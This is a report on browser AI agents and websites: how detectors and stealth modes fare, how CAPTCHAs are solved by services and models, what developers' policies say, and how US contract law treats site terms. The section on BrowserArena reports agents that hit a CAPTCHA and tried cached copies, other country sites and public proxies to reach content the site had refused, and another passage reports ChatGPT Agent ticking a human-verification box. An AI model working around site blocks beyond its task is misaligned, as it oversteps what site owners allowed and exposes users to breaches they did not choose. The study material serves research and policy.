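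The researchers then protected the same pages with both of the controls against AI bots in Cloudflare's free plan and sent all seven agents to do their tasks. Six finished, and Cloudflare blocked only Manus, an agent owned by Meta, probably because Manus identifies itself. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots. Cloudflare also stopped some requests that came directly from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but not the browsers on the researchers' machines that were doing the tasks. The test used a free product built largely to keep out AI crawlers, so it is weak evidence of what Cloudflare's paying customers can detect.

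Kang and colleagues tested a classifier on six agents and 30 people. It was 100% accurate when it used behaviour from a whole session. With request timing instead, accuracy fell to 86%, with headers to 82%, and with the way the connection opened to 77%. The researchers also tested three traditional crawlers, which were easy to identify from connections and headers alone.

The study by Fayolle and colleagues comes closest to what a site owner would want to know, because they recorded which agents got past which defences. They set up nine protected sites. Seven had a single kind of defence, such as a robots.txt file, a CAPTCHA or Cloudflare's free bot protection, and two combined several. OpenClaw, a free agent that runs on the user's own computer, got into all nine. So did Anthropic's Claude for Chrome with one of the two models they tried. Neither agent is sold as a stealth product, but both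 used an ordinary copy of Chrome on a university connection, which left little for a stealth mode to disguise.

Stealth modes did not help much in this study. Browser Use's cloud browser passed Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's free bot protection in its normal mode, but failed both in stealth mode. With stealth on, Crawl4AI got past the Cloudflare protection that had stopped it before, but failed reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile, both of which it had passed without stealth.

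The result for Browser Use is hard to reconcile with the 93% that Mato reported for Cloudflare's sites a month or two later. The most likely explanation is the strange routing the researchers noticed, which sent stealth sessions through data-centre addresses with a bad reputation. If that was a mistake, the company may have fixed it by March. Either way, a customer who bought stealth in February could have got a browser that sites blocked more often.

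### A site can recognise an agent and still let it in

Anchor Browser is the clearest example of how rankings differ between tests. Botforensics (2026), a bot-detection firm, opened one test page with 11 hosted browsers on 23 April 2026 and counted how many of its detection rules each one triggered. It could detect all 11. Bright Data's browser triggered the fewest rules (three) and Anchor Browser's triggered the most (17). ScrapeOps' *Most "Stealth Browser" APIs Fail Browser Fingerprinting Tests* (2026) also put Anchor Browser last in November, with 24 points out of 100, where Browser Use got 98. But Anchor Browser came second in both of Browser Use's tests of whether real sites let browsers in.

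Both publishers have an interest in the results. Botforensics offers to show vendors how it detects their products, and ScrapeOps sells access to proxies. Their scores also depend on which flaws they chose to look for. Still, two separate tests found many flaws in Anchor Browser's disguise, and the sites mostly opened anyway. The sites either did not check for these flaws or did not consider them reason enough to block the browser.

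Fayolle and colleagues similarly found that they could identify every tool they tested, but their defences did not block all of them.

#### The evidence arrives late

A site usually has to classify a visitor before it has collected much behavioural data. In Wang and colleagues' study, the combined classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its full accuracy, and the behaviour-only classifier needed about three. Kang and colleagues' otherwise perfect classifier had an F1 score of only a little over 0.6 after three requests.

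Each visit in Browser Use's September test, by contrast, lasted at most 60 seconds and only had to load the site, so the site had almost no behaviour to analyse.

So the pass rates show a customer only that the kettle shop's page would probably open. They don't show whether the shop would accept the order, or cancel it the next day and close the account. *Benchmarks* lists a test of shopping agents in which Browser Use's own agent scored 91.8% across 500 stores, but the company chose the stores and warns that different parties graded the different agents.

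#### The researchers knew whom to expect

The classifiers in these studies were trained on examples of every agent they were later tested on. A real site also gets agents that were not in the training data, running on recently updated browsers. Wang and colleagues examined part of this problem by training the classifier on two tasks and testing it on the third. With behaviour alone, its score on the flight-booking pages fell from almost perfect to 0.63. With browser traits added, the score stayed above 0.93 on every task. A shop can train a classifier on its own checkout pages, so new pages may be less of a problem in practice than new agents.

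Most of the agents didn't try to hide either. Kang and colleagues argue that imitating a person on every layer at once would take a lot of resources, but they left testing this for future work.

*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) reports a test of a purpose-built agent with a disguised browser and imitation mouse movement and typing. The agent visited a decoy site that checked its visitors in the background, and the checks flagged none of its 12 sessions. That is a small sample, since checks that caught one such session in five would still miss all 12 about 7% of the time. The paper also acknowledges that checks it did not try might work. But the near-perfect scores of the earlier studies can't be assumed to hold for an agent whose maker has worked on the disguise.

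*Detecting Bot Detection* reports that between 45% and 53% of the disguised visits Venugopalan and colleagues bought in 2023 got past the two commercial services. The visits came from ordinary bots and predate today's cloud browsers, but the result falls within the range of the vendors' scores from March 2026. The researchers had no product to sell, unlike the vendors.

### What it costs to block the wrong visitor

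Even a low error rate becomes expensive when most visitors are people.

Suppose the kettle shop gets 100,000 visits a day, 1,000 of them from agents. It installs a detector that catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 2.58% of people, the rate that *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* sets for its own checks. The detector will flag 900 agents and about 2,550 people. Almost three out of four flagged visitors are people, so blocking everyone flagged would turn away far more people than agents, and some of those agents had come to buy a kettle.

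The same detector would be much more useful to a ticket seller on the morning of a big sale. If half of 100,000 visits came from software, it would flag 45,000 programs and about 1,290 people, so fewer than 3% of the flagged visitors would be human. The seller also has more to gain from blocking programs, because a tout's program takes seats that fans would have bought, whereas the kettle shop can usually order more kettles. This is one reason a pass rate measured on shops may be a poor guide to the pass rate on ticket sites, and vice versa.

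At the 0.01% rate that DataDome advertises, the kettle shop would wrongly flag only about ten people a day. But a detector usually achieves such a low rate by flagging only the visitors most likely to be bots, so it misses the agents that look most like people. A stealth product therefore only has to create enough doubt that the site lets the agent through rather than risk losing a customer, even if the agent wouldn't pass for human under close inspection.

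The academic studies don't show whether a shop could be stricter without wrongly flagging too many customers. Wang and colleagues' best classifier didn't wrongly flag any people, but it was tested on only about 110 human records, and a detector that wrongly flags nearly 3% of people could get the same result on a sample that small. In Kang and colleagues' study, the people shared a laptop, which made them easier to recognise as a group.

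The errors probably wouldn't affect all customers equally either. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* did not measure how often its checks would flag people who use phones, privacy extensions or assistive tools. A person who fills in forms by voice or with a switch instead of a mouse may well produce the kind of input that gives agents away. A stricter setting could lock that customer out of the shop.

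## How are CAPTCHAs solved, and what do they still prove?

If the kettle shop's anti-bot service is unsure about a visitor, it may show a CAPTCHA before the checkout. A browser agent can pay a service to solve the test, let its AI model try, or hand it to the user. The test may also never appear, because the site already trusts the browser. Paid services pass most kinds of CAPTCHA almost every time, for half a cent or less. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a person is at the keyboard, though the test still adds a small cost to every attempt.

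### Puzzles, checkboxes and scores

The oldest type of CAPTCHA is a puzzle. Early versions asked visitors to read distorted letters, and later ones ask them to pick the pictures that contain a bus, slide a jigsaw piece into place or click icons in a given order.

With a checkbox CAPTCHA, the visitor ticks "I'm not a robot". Google's reCAPTCHA v2 also checks the browser in the background, and shows a grid of pictures only if that check is inconclusive. An invisible version has no checkbox but can still show the grid.

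A score-based CAPTCHA, such as Google's reCAPTCHA v3, shows the visitor nothing. Its scores run from 0.0 to 1.0, and Google's default threshold for acceptance is 0.5. Cloudflare's Turnstile also works in the background, but it may show a checkbox.

Score-based CAPTCHAs are now the most common kind, at least on landing pages. *Broken Gates* found reCAPTCHA v3 on 67% of the pages where it detected one of four services, v2 on 25%, Turnstile on 5% and the puzzle provider hCaptcha on 3%. In *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, Salman and Bicakci (2026) say v2 survives because it is easy to set up and because some site owners want a check that visitors can see.

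All these tests end in much the same way. If the visitor passes, the CAPTCHA provider issues a token, a string of characters that works like a ticket. The browser sends the token to the shop with the order, and the shop's server checks it with the provider, which either says whether it is genuine or returns the score. The shop doesn't see the test, so it learns only that someone or something passed, which may not be the visitor who submitted the token.

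### Buying a pass

Solving services use that gap. A customer's program sends the service details of the test, and the service has it solved elsewhere and returns a token for the program to submit to the site. Services use human workers, software or both.

*Broken Gates* measured how well this works on seven login pages, each with a different CAPTCHA configuration. The researchers kept the pages online for more than eight months before the final tests, because some providers' scoring depends on a site's past traffic. They bought solutions from seven services and ran 100 trials for each test that a service offered. A trial counted as a success only if the CAPTCHA provider accepted the token.

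| Test | Services offering it | Success rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| hCaptcha, easy puzzles | 2 of 7 | 100% | 55 seconds |
| hCaptcha, hard puzzles | 2 of 7 | 58% and 100% | 93 seconds |
| reCAPTCHA v2, checkbox | 7 of 7 | 100% | 49 seconds |
| reCAPTCHA v2, invisible | 7 of 7 | 100% | 53 seconds |
| Turnstile, with a box | 6 of 7 | 100% | 14 seconds |
| Turnstile, invisible | 6 of 7 | 100% | 17 seconds |
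| reCAPTCHA v3 | 7 of 7 | 0–63%, 23% on average | 18 seconds |

Prices ranged from $0.10 to $5.00 per thousand solutions. The cheapest service didn't offer hCaptcha or Turnstile, and took well over 90 seconds on reCAPTCHA v2. The fastest returned a v2 or Turnstile token in 4 to 11 seconds, which suggests they use software. Others took 40 to 90 seconds, which could mean either human workers or a real browser, though the buyer can't tell which and doesn't need to know.

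Three of the seven services returned reCAPTCHA v3 tokens quickly, but the tokens' scores never reached the threshold. Only one service succeeded more than half the time.

### Why the score was harder to buy

A puzzle's answer is equally valid if someone else finds it on another computer, but a score describes the visit that produced the token. When a solving service produces the token on its own machines, Google scores a browser with little history. That is the most likely reason for the 23%, although Google does not publish how it calculates the score.

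An agent has an advantage over a solving service because it controls the browser that Google is scoring. *Broken Gates* tested four free agents in different browsers. Every visit scored 0.1 in the agents' own browsers, in a private Chrome window and in Chrome with a new Google account. The agents scored between 0.7 and 1.0 in a long-used copy of Chrome with an established Google account, and got in on 18 to 20 of 20 attempts. The few failures were logins that the agent never finished.

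So reCAPTCHA v3 gave high scores to a browser and an account with a history, and did not detect that software was in control. In a further test with two agents and four AI models, every completed login again scored at least 0.9, whichever model was choosing the clicks. The researchers used only desktop Chrome and their own pages, so a busy shop might see different results. But the result fits the earlier finding that agents in an ordinary Chrome got past all nine of another team's protected sites.

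Some vendors seek this kind of trust by agreement. Browserbase says that its anti-bot partners recognise its "Verified" sessions as legitimate, and that these sessions meet significantly fewer CAPTCHAs. OpenAI explains in *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* that ChatGPT's cloud browser signs its requests. A site can use the signature to identify the agent and admit it, so the agent doesn't have to pass as a person.

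### Can the AI model solve the puzzle itself?

In May 2025, browser agents failed most of the CAPTCHAs in one benchmark. For *Open CaptchaWorld*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) built 225 puzzles of 20 types, such as counting dice, aligning a slider and clicking icons in sequence. They left out distorted text and simple picture sorting because ordinary image software could already do both. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best agent, running OpenAI's o3, solved 40%, and agents running the other eight models solved between 5% and 25%. Each agent seems to have tried each type only once, so 40% may mean eight puzzles out of 20, and small differences between models mean little.

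Nine months later, much the same team reported in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) that newer models had broken several of these types. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solved every puzzle that asked for a particular animal, and 80% to 90% of the "Bingo" puzzles, in which the visitor swaps two pictures to complete a line. The researchers attribute these results to the way the puzzles break down into short steps that an agent can check one at a time. In Bingo, an agent reads the grid, lists the possible swaps, picks one that works and clicks twice.

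The team then designed 27 new types, and the leading agents solved fewer than one in ten. In one jigsaw puzzle, the agent looked at the right part of the page but pressed "Submit" without dragging a piece. Site owners can take only limited reassurance from the low scores, because the team kept just those types that current agents failed, and the types from 2025 had also looked safe when they were new.

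*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026) tested eight models on ten families of CAPTCHA puzzles. Some pages had distracting content around the CAPTCHA, and some puzzles came in a harder version. In another condition, a correct answer counted only if the agent's clicks and drags were a plausible way of reaching it.

| Share of puzzles solved | Clean page | Distracting page | Harder puzzles | Clicks and drags also checked |
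|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 62% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 70% | 37% | 26% |

The last two columns cover only some of the families, but that does not explain the drop, because Claude Opus 4.6 solved 88% on the same eight families when only the answer counted and 24% when its actions counted too. For example, it usually knew where the slider belonged but did not drag it there in a way that satisfied the rules. A site that records how visitors solve a puzzle could therefore catch many agents that get it right. However, Song and colleagues wrote these rules themselves and do not claim that the rules reproduce a commercial provider's checks.

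A newer and larger test suggests that the remaining gap is partly a matter of training. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave 4,000 puzzles of 20 types to three commercial models and two people. The people solved 94.1%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 69.2%, Claude Sonnet 4 55.6% and GPT-5.4 49.4%. Training a small open model on thousands of worked examples raised its score from 11.4% to 71.7%. Before training, the model had often failed because it never pressed the button to submit its answer.

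Those rates are for one attempt. With five attempts, an earlier version of the trained model solved 86% of the puzzles at least once, so a site that lets visitors keep trying is easier to get into than the single-attempt rate suggests.

Better tools help older models too. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 25% of the *Open CaptchaWorld* puzzles in 2025. In October 2026, *CaptchaAgent* (2026) reported 46.8% for the same model after adding software that picks out the objects in the picture and checks the result. None of these tests included the strongest models on sale by December 2026, so the figures probably understate what an agent can now do.

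A vendor may still avoid using a large general model for this because of the price. Salman and Bicakci put the cost of an earlier system based on GPT-4o at 2.4 cents per solution, several times what a solving service charges. Their own solver runs a fast image recogniser and uses a larger model only when the recogniser's confidence is low. The larger model's answers then serve as training examples, so the recogniser usually learns a new kind of object after one or two puzzles. The combination correctly named 85.4% of individual reCAPTCHA v2 pictures, but a puzzle contains nine or more, so the share of whole puzzles solved may be quite different. More important for a site owner, the solver recovered each time the researchers altered the pictures to confuse it, through a simulated year of monthly changes.

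### Looking for another way in

An agent that can't solve a CAPTCHA may try something else. In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) gave five models 220 harmless tasks, such as finding the cheapest hotel in Houston for certain dates. The tasks involved looking something up on Expedia, a travel site that reliably showed their agents a CAPTCHA. Another AI model then read the records of each run and noted what the agent had tried.

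OpenAI's o4-mini was the most persistent. It searched Google for other links to the site in every task, tried the mobile version in 59%, looked for a copy in Google's cache in 45% and tried Expedia's site for another country in 29%. In three of the 220 tasks, it tried to use a public proxy. Of these methods, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried only the Google search. In 60% of its tasks it went to a different travel site instead, which o4-mini did in 5%.

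An agent that goes to a competitor has accepted Expedia's refusal, and Expedia has lost a visitor. One that turns to a cached copy or a proxy is still trying to get the content Expedia refused it. A Google search could be either, or just the ordinary way to begin. The percentages are only as reliable as the model that read the records, which was o4-mini itself, and all five models are now old. Still, the study shows that an agent may start working around a barrier when its user has asked only for a hotel price, and that how far it goes depends heavily on the model.

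### What the model developers say

OpenAI has the clearest record, and its position has become more cautious. When it introduced its first computer-using model in January 2025, it listed "responding to CAPTCHA forms" among the sensitive actions the model would ask the user to confirm. That July, Futurism described screenshots in which ChatGPT Agent ticked Cloudflare's box for human visitors and reported that the challenge "was successful". OpenAI said at the time, according to The Independent, that the agent would always ask permission before taking consequential actions. If its January list still applied, those actions included ticking the box.

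OpenAI has since withdrawn that product and points users to a cloud browser within ChatGPT Work, according to its page *ChatGPT agent*. In July 2026, *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* told users that the task "may stop" if a website presented a CAPTCHA. By August, OpenAI had changed this guidance to say that ChatGPT asks the user to take over the browser when it gets stuck, and that each website ultimately decides on access. The handover was unreliable at first. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer had to deal with a CAPTCHA by hand at one login, and on other occasions could not take over because the controls had frozen.

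Anthropic's rules concern the user's safety more than what website owners want. *Claude in Chrome* says that Claude waits for approval before purchases, other financial actions and anything the user can't undo. *Using Claude in Chrome safely* adds that Claude cannot open adult or piracy sites and asks before it visits financial ones. None of these rules clearly covers ticking a box to claim to be human.

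The evidence for Perplexity and Google comes from tests rather than stated rules. Perplexity's Comet declined every trial in *Broken Gates*, which asked it to log in to a page protected by a CAPTCHA. But Comet objected to filling in the login form, citing concerns about bypassing authentication, so we can't infer from its refusal what it would do at a CAPTCHA in a shop where the user had already logged in. In the Expedia tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried fewer workarounds than o4-mini and never looked for a cached copy. But it was running in Browser Use's toolkit, so this was the behaviour of the model, not of a Google product.

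A developer's rule for its own product may have no effect on a start-up that uses only the model. Steel's *OpenAI Computer Use* explains how a customer can send screenshots of a Steel browser to OpenAI's model and pass the model's clicks back to the browser. If Steel's own CAPTCHA solver finishes before the next screenshot goes to OpenAI, the model receives no image of the CAPTCHA and so doesn't prompt the user about it.

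### What a pass still shows

A valid CAPTCHA token does not show that the visitor is a person. With the slower solving services, a paid worker may well have solved the puzzle on the visitor's behalf. *Broken Gates* advises site owners to treat a completed challenge as weak evidence and to make sure that a token works only for the request it belongs to.

A solved CAPTCHA does show that somebody bore a cost, but how much that matters depends on the number of attempts. The start-up's assistant needs to pass only once to buy a kettle, which adds at most half a cent to a run that already costs about four cents. A thief who wants to try a million stolen passwords would pay between $100 and $5,000 at the same prices, and most of those passwords will fail. A CAPTCHA can therefore still deter mass abuse that earns very little per attempt, but it hardly deters an agent with one errand, whether or not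 the shop's terms forbid that agent.

OpenAI evidently considers the burden of CAPTCHAs worth imposing. In *CAPTCHAs in ChatGPT*, it says it shows its own visitors game-like puzzles to "help minimize bot activity and spam".

A good score is evidence that the provider recognizes the browser and the account. It is harder to say how much effort an attacker would need to get one. A new Google account was not enough in the tests, so an attacker would need an established one. But the researchers used the same account repeatedly, with different agents and on different pages, and the later visits took no extra preparation. A site that relies on the score is trusting people not to lend, sell or automate their accounts. The kettle buyer who turns on an assistant has automated an account, perhaps without thinking that a shop would mind.

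### People who fail the test

People also fail CAPTCHAs, which is one argument for letting agents solve them. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the two human participants solved only 65.5% of the puzzles where they had to pick pictures from a grid of nine, and 73.5% of those where they had to mark every square containing an object. The trained model outperformed them on five of the 20 puzzle types. Someone with poor eyesight or an unsteady hand would presumably do worse than these two willing participants, and a blind person cannot do a picture puzzle at all.

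For a blind user, an agent that solves the test is doing what a sighted friend might do. OpenAI's handover doesn't help because it returns the puzzle to the user, who can't solve it. Providers offer audio versions, but *Broken Gates* notes that ordinary speech recognition can defeat those, so bots can get through them too.

Vendors sell CAPTCHA solving for more uses than the argument justifies. It justifies solving a test for a person whom the test wrongly excludes, but not for a program collecting prices from thousands of pages. The token looks the same in both cases, so the shop cannot use the CAPTCHA alone to allow one and refuse the other. Tests without a puzzle spare people the difficulty of solving one, but they can penalise an unusual browser instead. OpenAI advises users who keep meeting CAPTCHAs to check for a VPN, unusual browser settings or extensions that might interfere, but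 some people depend on them.

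## What do websites' terms say about agents, and whom do they bind?

Amazon, eBay, LinkedIn and Ticketmaster all restrict browser agents in their terms, and Amazon and eBay now mention them explicitly. These terms bind only the people and companies that accepted them, usually the user who opened the account. The start-up and the vendor may never have accepted them, though their position weakens if they keep using a site after it sends them a warning letter. Even if the breach is clear, a shop would struggle to show that it lost money when an agent ordered a kettle.

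### The clauses

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (30 May 2025) contain the most detailed rules on agents. They define an agent as software or a service that acts for someone autonomously or semi-autonomously. An agent must give its name in the user-agent string of every request, truthfully answer any prompt about whether it is a person or a computer, and stay away once Amazon tells it to. It must not imitate the speed or pattern of human typing, get around Amazon's blocks, or complete a CAPTCHA.

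This rules out most of what a stealth mode does. An agent that hands the CAPTCHA to its user might comply, because a person then completes the test. But an honest agent could still breach another part of the same document. Amazon's general licence to use the store excludes data-gathering robots and any collection of product listings or prices, and an assistant would almost certainly have to read prices to find a kettle under $40.

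Amazon kept the section on agents in the latest update of its terms, of 14 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026). Similar rules have applied since March 2026 to software used by merchants who sell through the store. Amazon told them that AI agents must identify themselves and stop access on request.

eBay takes a simpler approach. The Canadian agreement that eBay (2023) published already banned robots and "other automated means" of access unless eBay had given permission first. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, compares the main US agreement before and after 20 February 2026. The old version had the same general ban. The new one adds examples: buy-for-me agents, bots driven by language models, and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review". eBay had put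 similar wording in its robots.txt file in December 2025, as CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist* reports.

The ban covers automated access for any purpose, and the phrase about human review is only one example, so an agent is probably still banned even if the user approves the order. The change did more to make the ban noticeable than to widen it. Morton's *eBay User Agreement Update June 2026* lists no further change to the clause.

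LinkedIn doesn't mention AI agents in its ban. LinkedIn's *User Agreement* (2024) forbids "bots or other unauthorized automated methods" for using the site, sending messages or posting, and it also forbids members to bypass access controls. The current agreement dates from November 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *LinkedIn User Agreement* (2026), an automated tracker of such documents. ContentIn's *LinkedIn Automation vs MCP* (2026) found the same wording on bots in July 2026. (ContentIn sells writing software for LinkedIn, so it has reason to read the clause closely and also to read it in its own favour.)

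An undated version of Ticketmaster's *Terms of Use*, probably from before the August 2025 revision, prohibits using automated software to search for, reserve or buy tickets. It also sets numerical limits, such as 1,000 pages in 24 hours, that would apply to a program even if it looked human.

| | Automated use | Disguise and blocks | Who may be exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, May 2025 | Allowed for agents that follow the rules | No imitating people, completing CAPTCHAs or avoiding blocks | Nobody, but Amazon allows agents that identify themselves until it tells them to stop |
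| eBay, February 2026 | Banned, with buying agents as an example | No circumventing technical measures (2023 Canadian version) | Anyone with eBay's prior express permission |
| LinkedIn, November 2024 | Bots banned | No bypassing of access controls or use limits | Anyone with LinkedIn's separate written permission |
| Ticketmaster, undated | Automated searching and buying banned | No circumventing CAPTCHAs or concealing identity | Public search engines, for indexing only |

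Some older rules could apply to a cloud browser even if they were written without agents in mind. LinkedIn bans the use of another person's account, and gives "sharing log-in credentials or copying cookies" as examples. eBay's 2023 agreement forbids sharing login details with third parties. A vendor that saves a user's login may therefore cause a breach before the agent acts. Ticketmaster forbids customers to use multiple IP addresses to hide their identity when they buy, which could well cover a residential proxy. A local agent browser avoids both problems more easily, because the cookie and the connection belong to the user.

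### When terms become a contract

Under US law, a website's terms bind only visitors who accept them. Courts judge acceptance from what the visitor saw and did.

The safest way for a site to bind visitors to its terms is to show them the terms and make them tick a box or press "I agree", which lawyers call clickwrap. Courts usually enforce such terms even if the visitor never read them. With browsewrap, the site only links to its terms and declares that anyone who uses the site accepts them. Amazon, LinkedIn and Ticketmaster make this declaration, and LinkedIn's expressly covers visitors without an account.

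Courts are much less willing to enforce browsewrap. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Washington and other western states, refused to hold a shopper to terms behind a link on every page. The link was close to the checkout buttons, but the site gave no notice that buying meant agreeing to the terms.

Many sites use something in between, such as a line near the sign-up button saying that the visitor agrees by continuing. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that such terms bind a visitor who did not actually know them only if the notice is reasonably conspicuous and the visitor does something, such as clicking a button, that unambiguously shows agreement. Small details can decide such a case. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the court did not enforce the terms where one screen told visitors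 that they agreed by "signing up" but its button read "Continue".

A company that knows a website's terms can be bound by them even if the site gave poor notice. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio's robots queried Register.com's database every day, and terms came with every answer. Verio argued that it had never agreed to the terms because they always arrived after the data. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, compared Verio to someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand every day and sees the price only after the first bite. That person can claim not to have known about the price on the first day, but not after repeated visits.

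Southwest Airlines also relied on the defendant's knowledge of its terms, which prohibited automated copying of fares. It had sent warning letters to Kiwi, an online travel agency that was collecting fares from Southwest's site and reselling tickets. In 2021 a federal court in Texas found that Southwest was likely to win on breach of contract and ordered Kiwi to stop while the case continued. For a site that wants to act against a company, a warning letter may therefore matter more than the wording of its footer.

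Changes to the terms need notice as well. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that a company couldn't bind an existing customer to new terms just by posting them on its website. Amazon announced its August 2026 changes by email. It treats continued use as acceptance and, according to PPC Land, offers no opt-out. eBay also sent an email and gave existing users a month before the new wording applied. A user who opened an account in 2015 could still argue that they never received adequate notice of the agent rules, but that argument is weaker if the company sent an email that mentioned bots, as eBay did.

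### When the agent clicks "I agree"

Suppose the kettle buyer has no account, and the shop requires guests to tick a box accepting its terms before they can pay. Those terms ban automated purchases. The assistant ticks the box, and the user never sees the page.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, covers part of this situation. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without a person's review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The shop's checkout is also an electronic agent, so the section seems to apply. The user can't escape the contract merely because no human clicked.

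Section 14 leaves the contract's terms to other law and doesn't settle who the parties are. The federal E-SIGN Act similarly protects contracts formed by electronic agents, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". So a court still has to decide whose act it legally was when the agent ticked the box.

#### A tool or a representative

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, called the principal. An agent binds the principal when it acts within its authority, and authority to do a job normally includes the steps the job requires. By this reasoning, someone who asks an agent to buy a kettle has authorised it to tick the box required for guest checkout, but not to buy a $90 annual membership offered on the same page.

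Software doesn't qualify as an agent in this sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US agency law, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction unexpectedly. UETA's official commentary similarly holds a tool's user responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own.

The two approaches give the same result for an ordinary kettle order, but different results when the software does something unexpected. Under agency rules, the user can argue that the assistant exceeded its authority. If the assistant is a tool, that defence is harder to make and the user bears more of the risk, including for the $90 membership. UETA's drafters saw that treating software as a tool might become awkward. Their commentary mentions that programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and leaves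 it to courts to adapt the definition.

Courts have hardly begun to allocate responsibility for AI agents. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) quotes the Ninth Circuit, in the Amazon case, as finding "little to no existing caselaw" on how to do it. The court called Perplexity's Assistant a tool, but only for the purposes of computer-access law.

#### Notice that nobody saw

The rules on conspicuous notice are based on the assumption that a person looks at the page. A browser agent that works from the page's code can read pale grey text as easily as a bold heading, while its user sees neither. If a human representative had made the purchase, the law would usually treat the principal as knowing what the representative learned. There is no equally settled rule on whether users are treated as knowing what a language model processes for them.

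The shop can argue that a user who delegates a purchase has chosen not to look, like someone who clicks without reading. This argument is strong for routine terms that any shopper would expect. It is weaker for an unusual fee or a restriction in a place where a person would not have noticed it, because the user could have avoided being bound by that term by shopping without an agent.

Under agency law, a principal can later approve a deal that an agent made without authority, but only as a whole. If a user objects to the terms but keeps the kettle after learning what the assistant agreed to, the shop can argue that the user accepted the terms too.

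Oddly, the software that ticks the box to accept the contract is software that the contract bans. The ban doesn't make the agreement impossible, though, just as a person who has a dog can still sign a lease that forbids dogs.

### Which of the parties has accepted?

#### The user

If the user buying the kettle has an account, they are the easiest party to bind, regardless of what the assistant clicked, because they probably accepted some version of the terms when they signed up. Amazon's customers also accept responsibility for "all activities that occur under your account or password", and the agent section of Amazon's terms applies to anyone who lets an agent use its services. The user's best arguments would be that the sign-up page gave poor notice of the terms, or that the site added the agent rules later and the user never received notice of them.

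A court can refuse to enforce a term that a customer has accepted if the term is unconscionable, meaning extremely one-sided and imposed on someone with little choice. TicketNews' *New Ticketmaster TCs Very Close to Line of Violating Arbitration Judgement* (2025) reports that an appeals court refused to enforce an earlier Ticketmaster clause that sent customers' disputes to private arbitration, and that the court stressed Ticketmaster's dominance of the ticket business. Ticketmaster's current terms took effect on 12 August 2025, as ConductAtlas' *Ticketmaster Terms of Use* records, and still require arbitration. A ban on bots that buy tickets would be harder to attack as unconscionable, since it protects other customers as well as the company.

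#### The customer

The start-up may have no account at the shop and may have visited it only through its program. If the start-up buys in the user's name, with the user's account and card, it resembles a representative acting for a known principal. Such a representative isn't normally a party to the contract. That changes if the start-up orders through its own account and passes the kettle on, because the shop then deals only with the start-up and doesn't know about the user.

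A company may also have accepted a site's terms for an unrelated reason, as in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles to help employers predict which staff might leave. It was also a LinkedIn user and had accepted the User Agreement. The case is best known for its earlier rulings on computer-access law, which favoured hiQ. But in November 2022 Edward Chen, a federal district judge in California, ruled that the agreement plainly prohibited hiQ's scraping. He also found hiQ itself in breach because contractors it paid to check data had used fake profiles.

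hiQ did keep one defence. LinkedIn had apparently known about the scraping for years before it objected, and the judge left it to a trial to decide whether LinkedIn had thereby given up its right to complain. There was no trial, because the companies agreed on a judgment the next month. But the point matters for any site that recognises agents and lets them in anyway. LinkedIn's agreement contains a clause against this defence, under which a failure to act on a breach doesn't waive the right to enforce the contract later. Such clauses help a site, though they don't always settle the question.

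#### The vendor

Contract claims are weakest against the vendor, because a site would have to show that the vendor accepted its terms. Amazon's agent section covers anyone who would "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", and "enable" seems to describe a cloud-browser company, but that description doesn't make the company a party to the contract.

A shop could argue that its terms bind the vendor too, because the vendor's own machines request the shop's pages and, after a warning letter, the vendor knows the terms. The vendor would answer that it only rents out the browser and that its customer decides where the browser goes. This answer is weaker for a vendor that tests its product on real shops. Browser Use, for example, chose the sites for its two stealth tests and visited them for its own purposes.

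LinkedIn may have the strongest case. Its agreement forbids members to "develop, support or use" software for scraping the site. A vendor that recruits staff through a LinkedIn page has probably accepted that agreement, much as hiQ had. The main dispute would then be whether a general-purpose browser is software "to scrape" LinkedIn.

If the vendor never accepted the shop's terms, the shop can still accuse it of helping the user break a contract, but that is a different claim with its own requirements.

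### Collecting public pages without an account

Many agents never log in and just read prices, reviews or profiles that anyone can see. In 2024, two California rulings on Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and proxy services, made it harder to challenge such collection as a breach of contract.

Meta sued Bright Data for collecting data from Facebook and Instagram. Bright Data had held accounts on both and accepted their terms. In January 2024 Judge Chen, who had ruled against hiQ, ruled for Bright Data. He read Meta's terms as governing people's use of their accounts, so they did not cover what Bright Data collected while logged out. Meta had no evidence that the company had collected anything from behind a login. He also rejected the argument that Bright Data's earlier agreement to the terms permanently barred it from scraping public pages, even after it closed its accounts.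 Meta dropped the case a month later.

The ruling was about the wording of one contract, and a site can change its wording. Since January 2025, Meta's terms have prohibited automated collection whether or not the collector is logged in. This addresses the judge's reading of the old terms, but it doesn't help Meta against a visitor who never had an account and never accepted the new terms.

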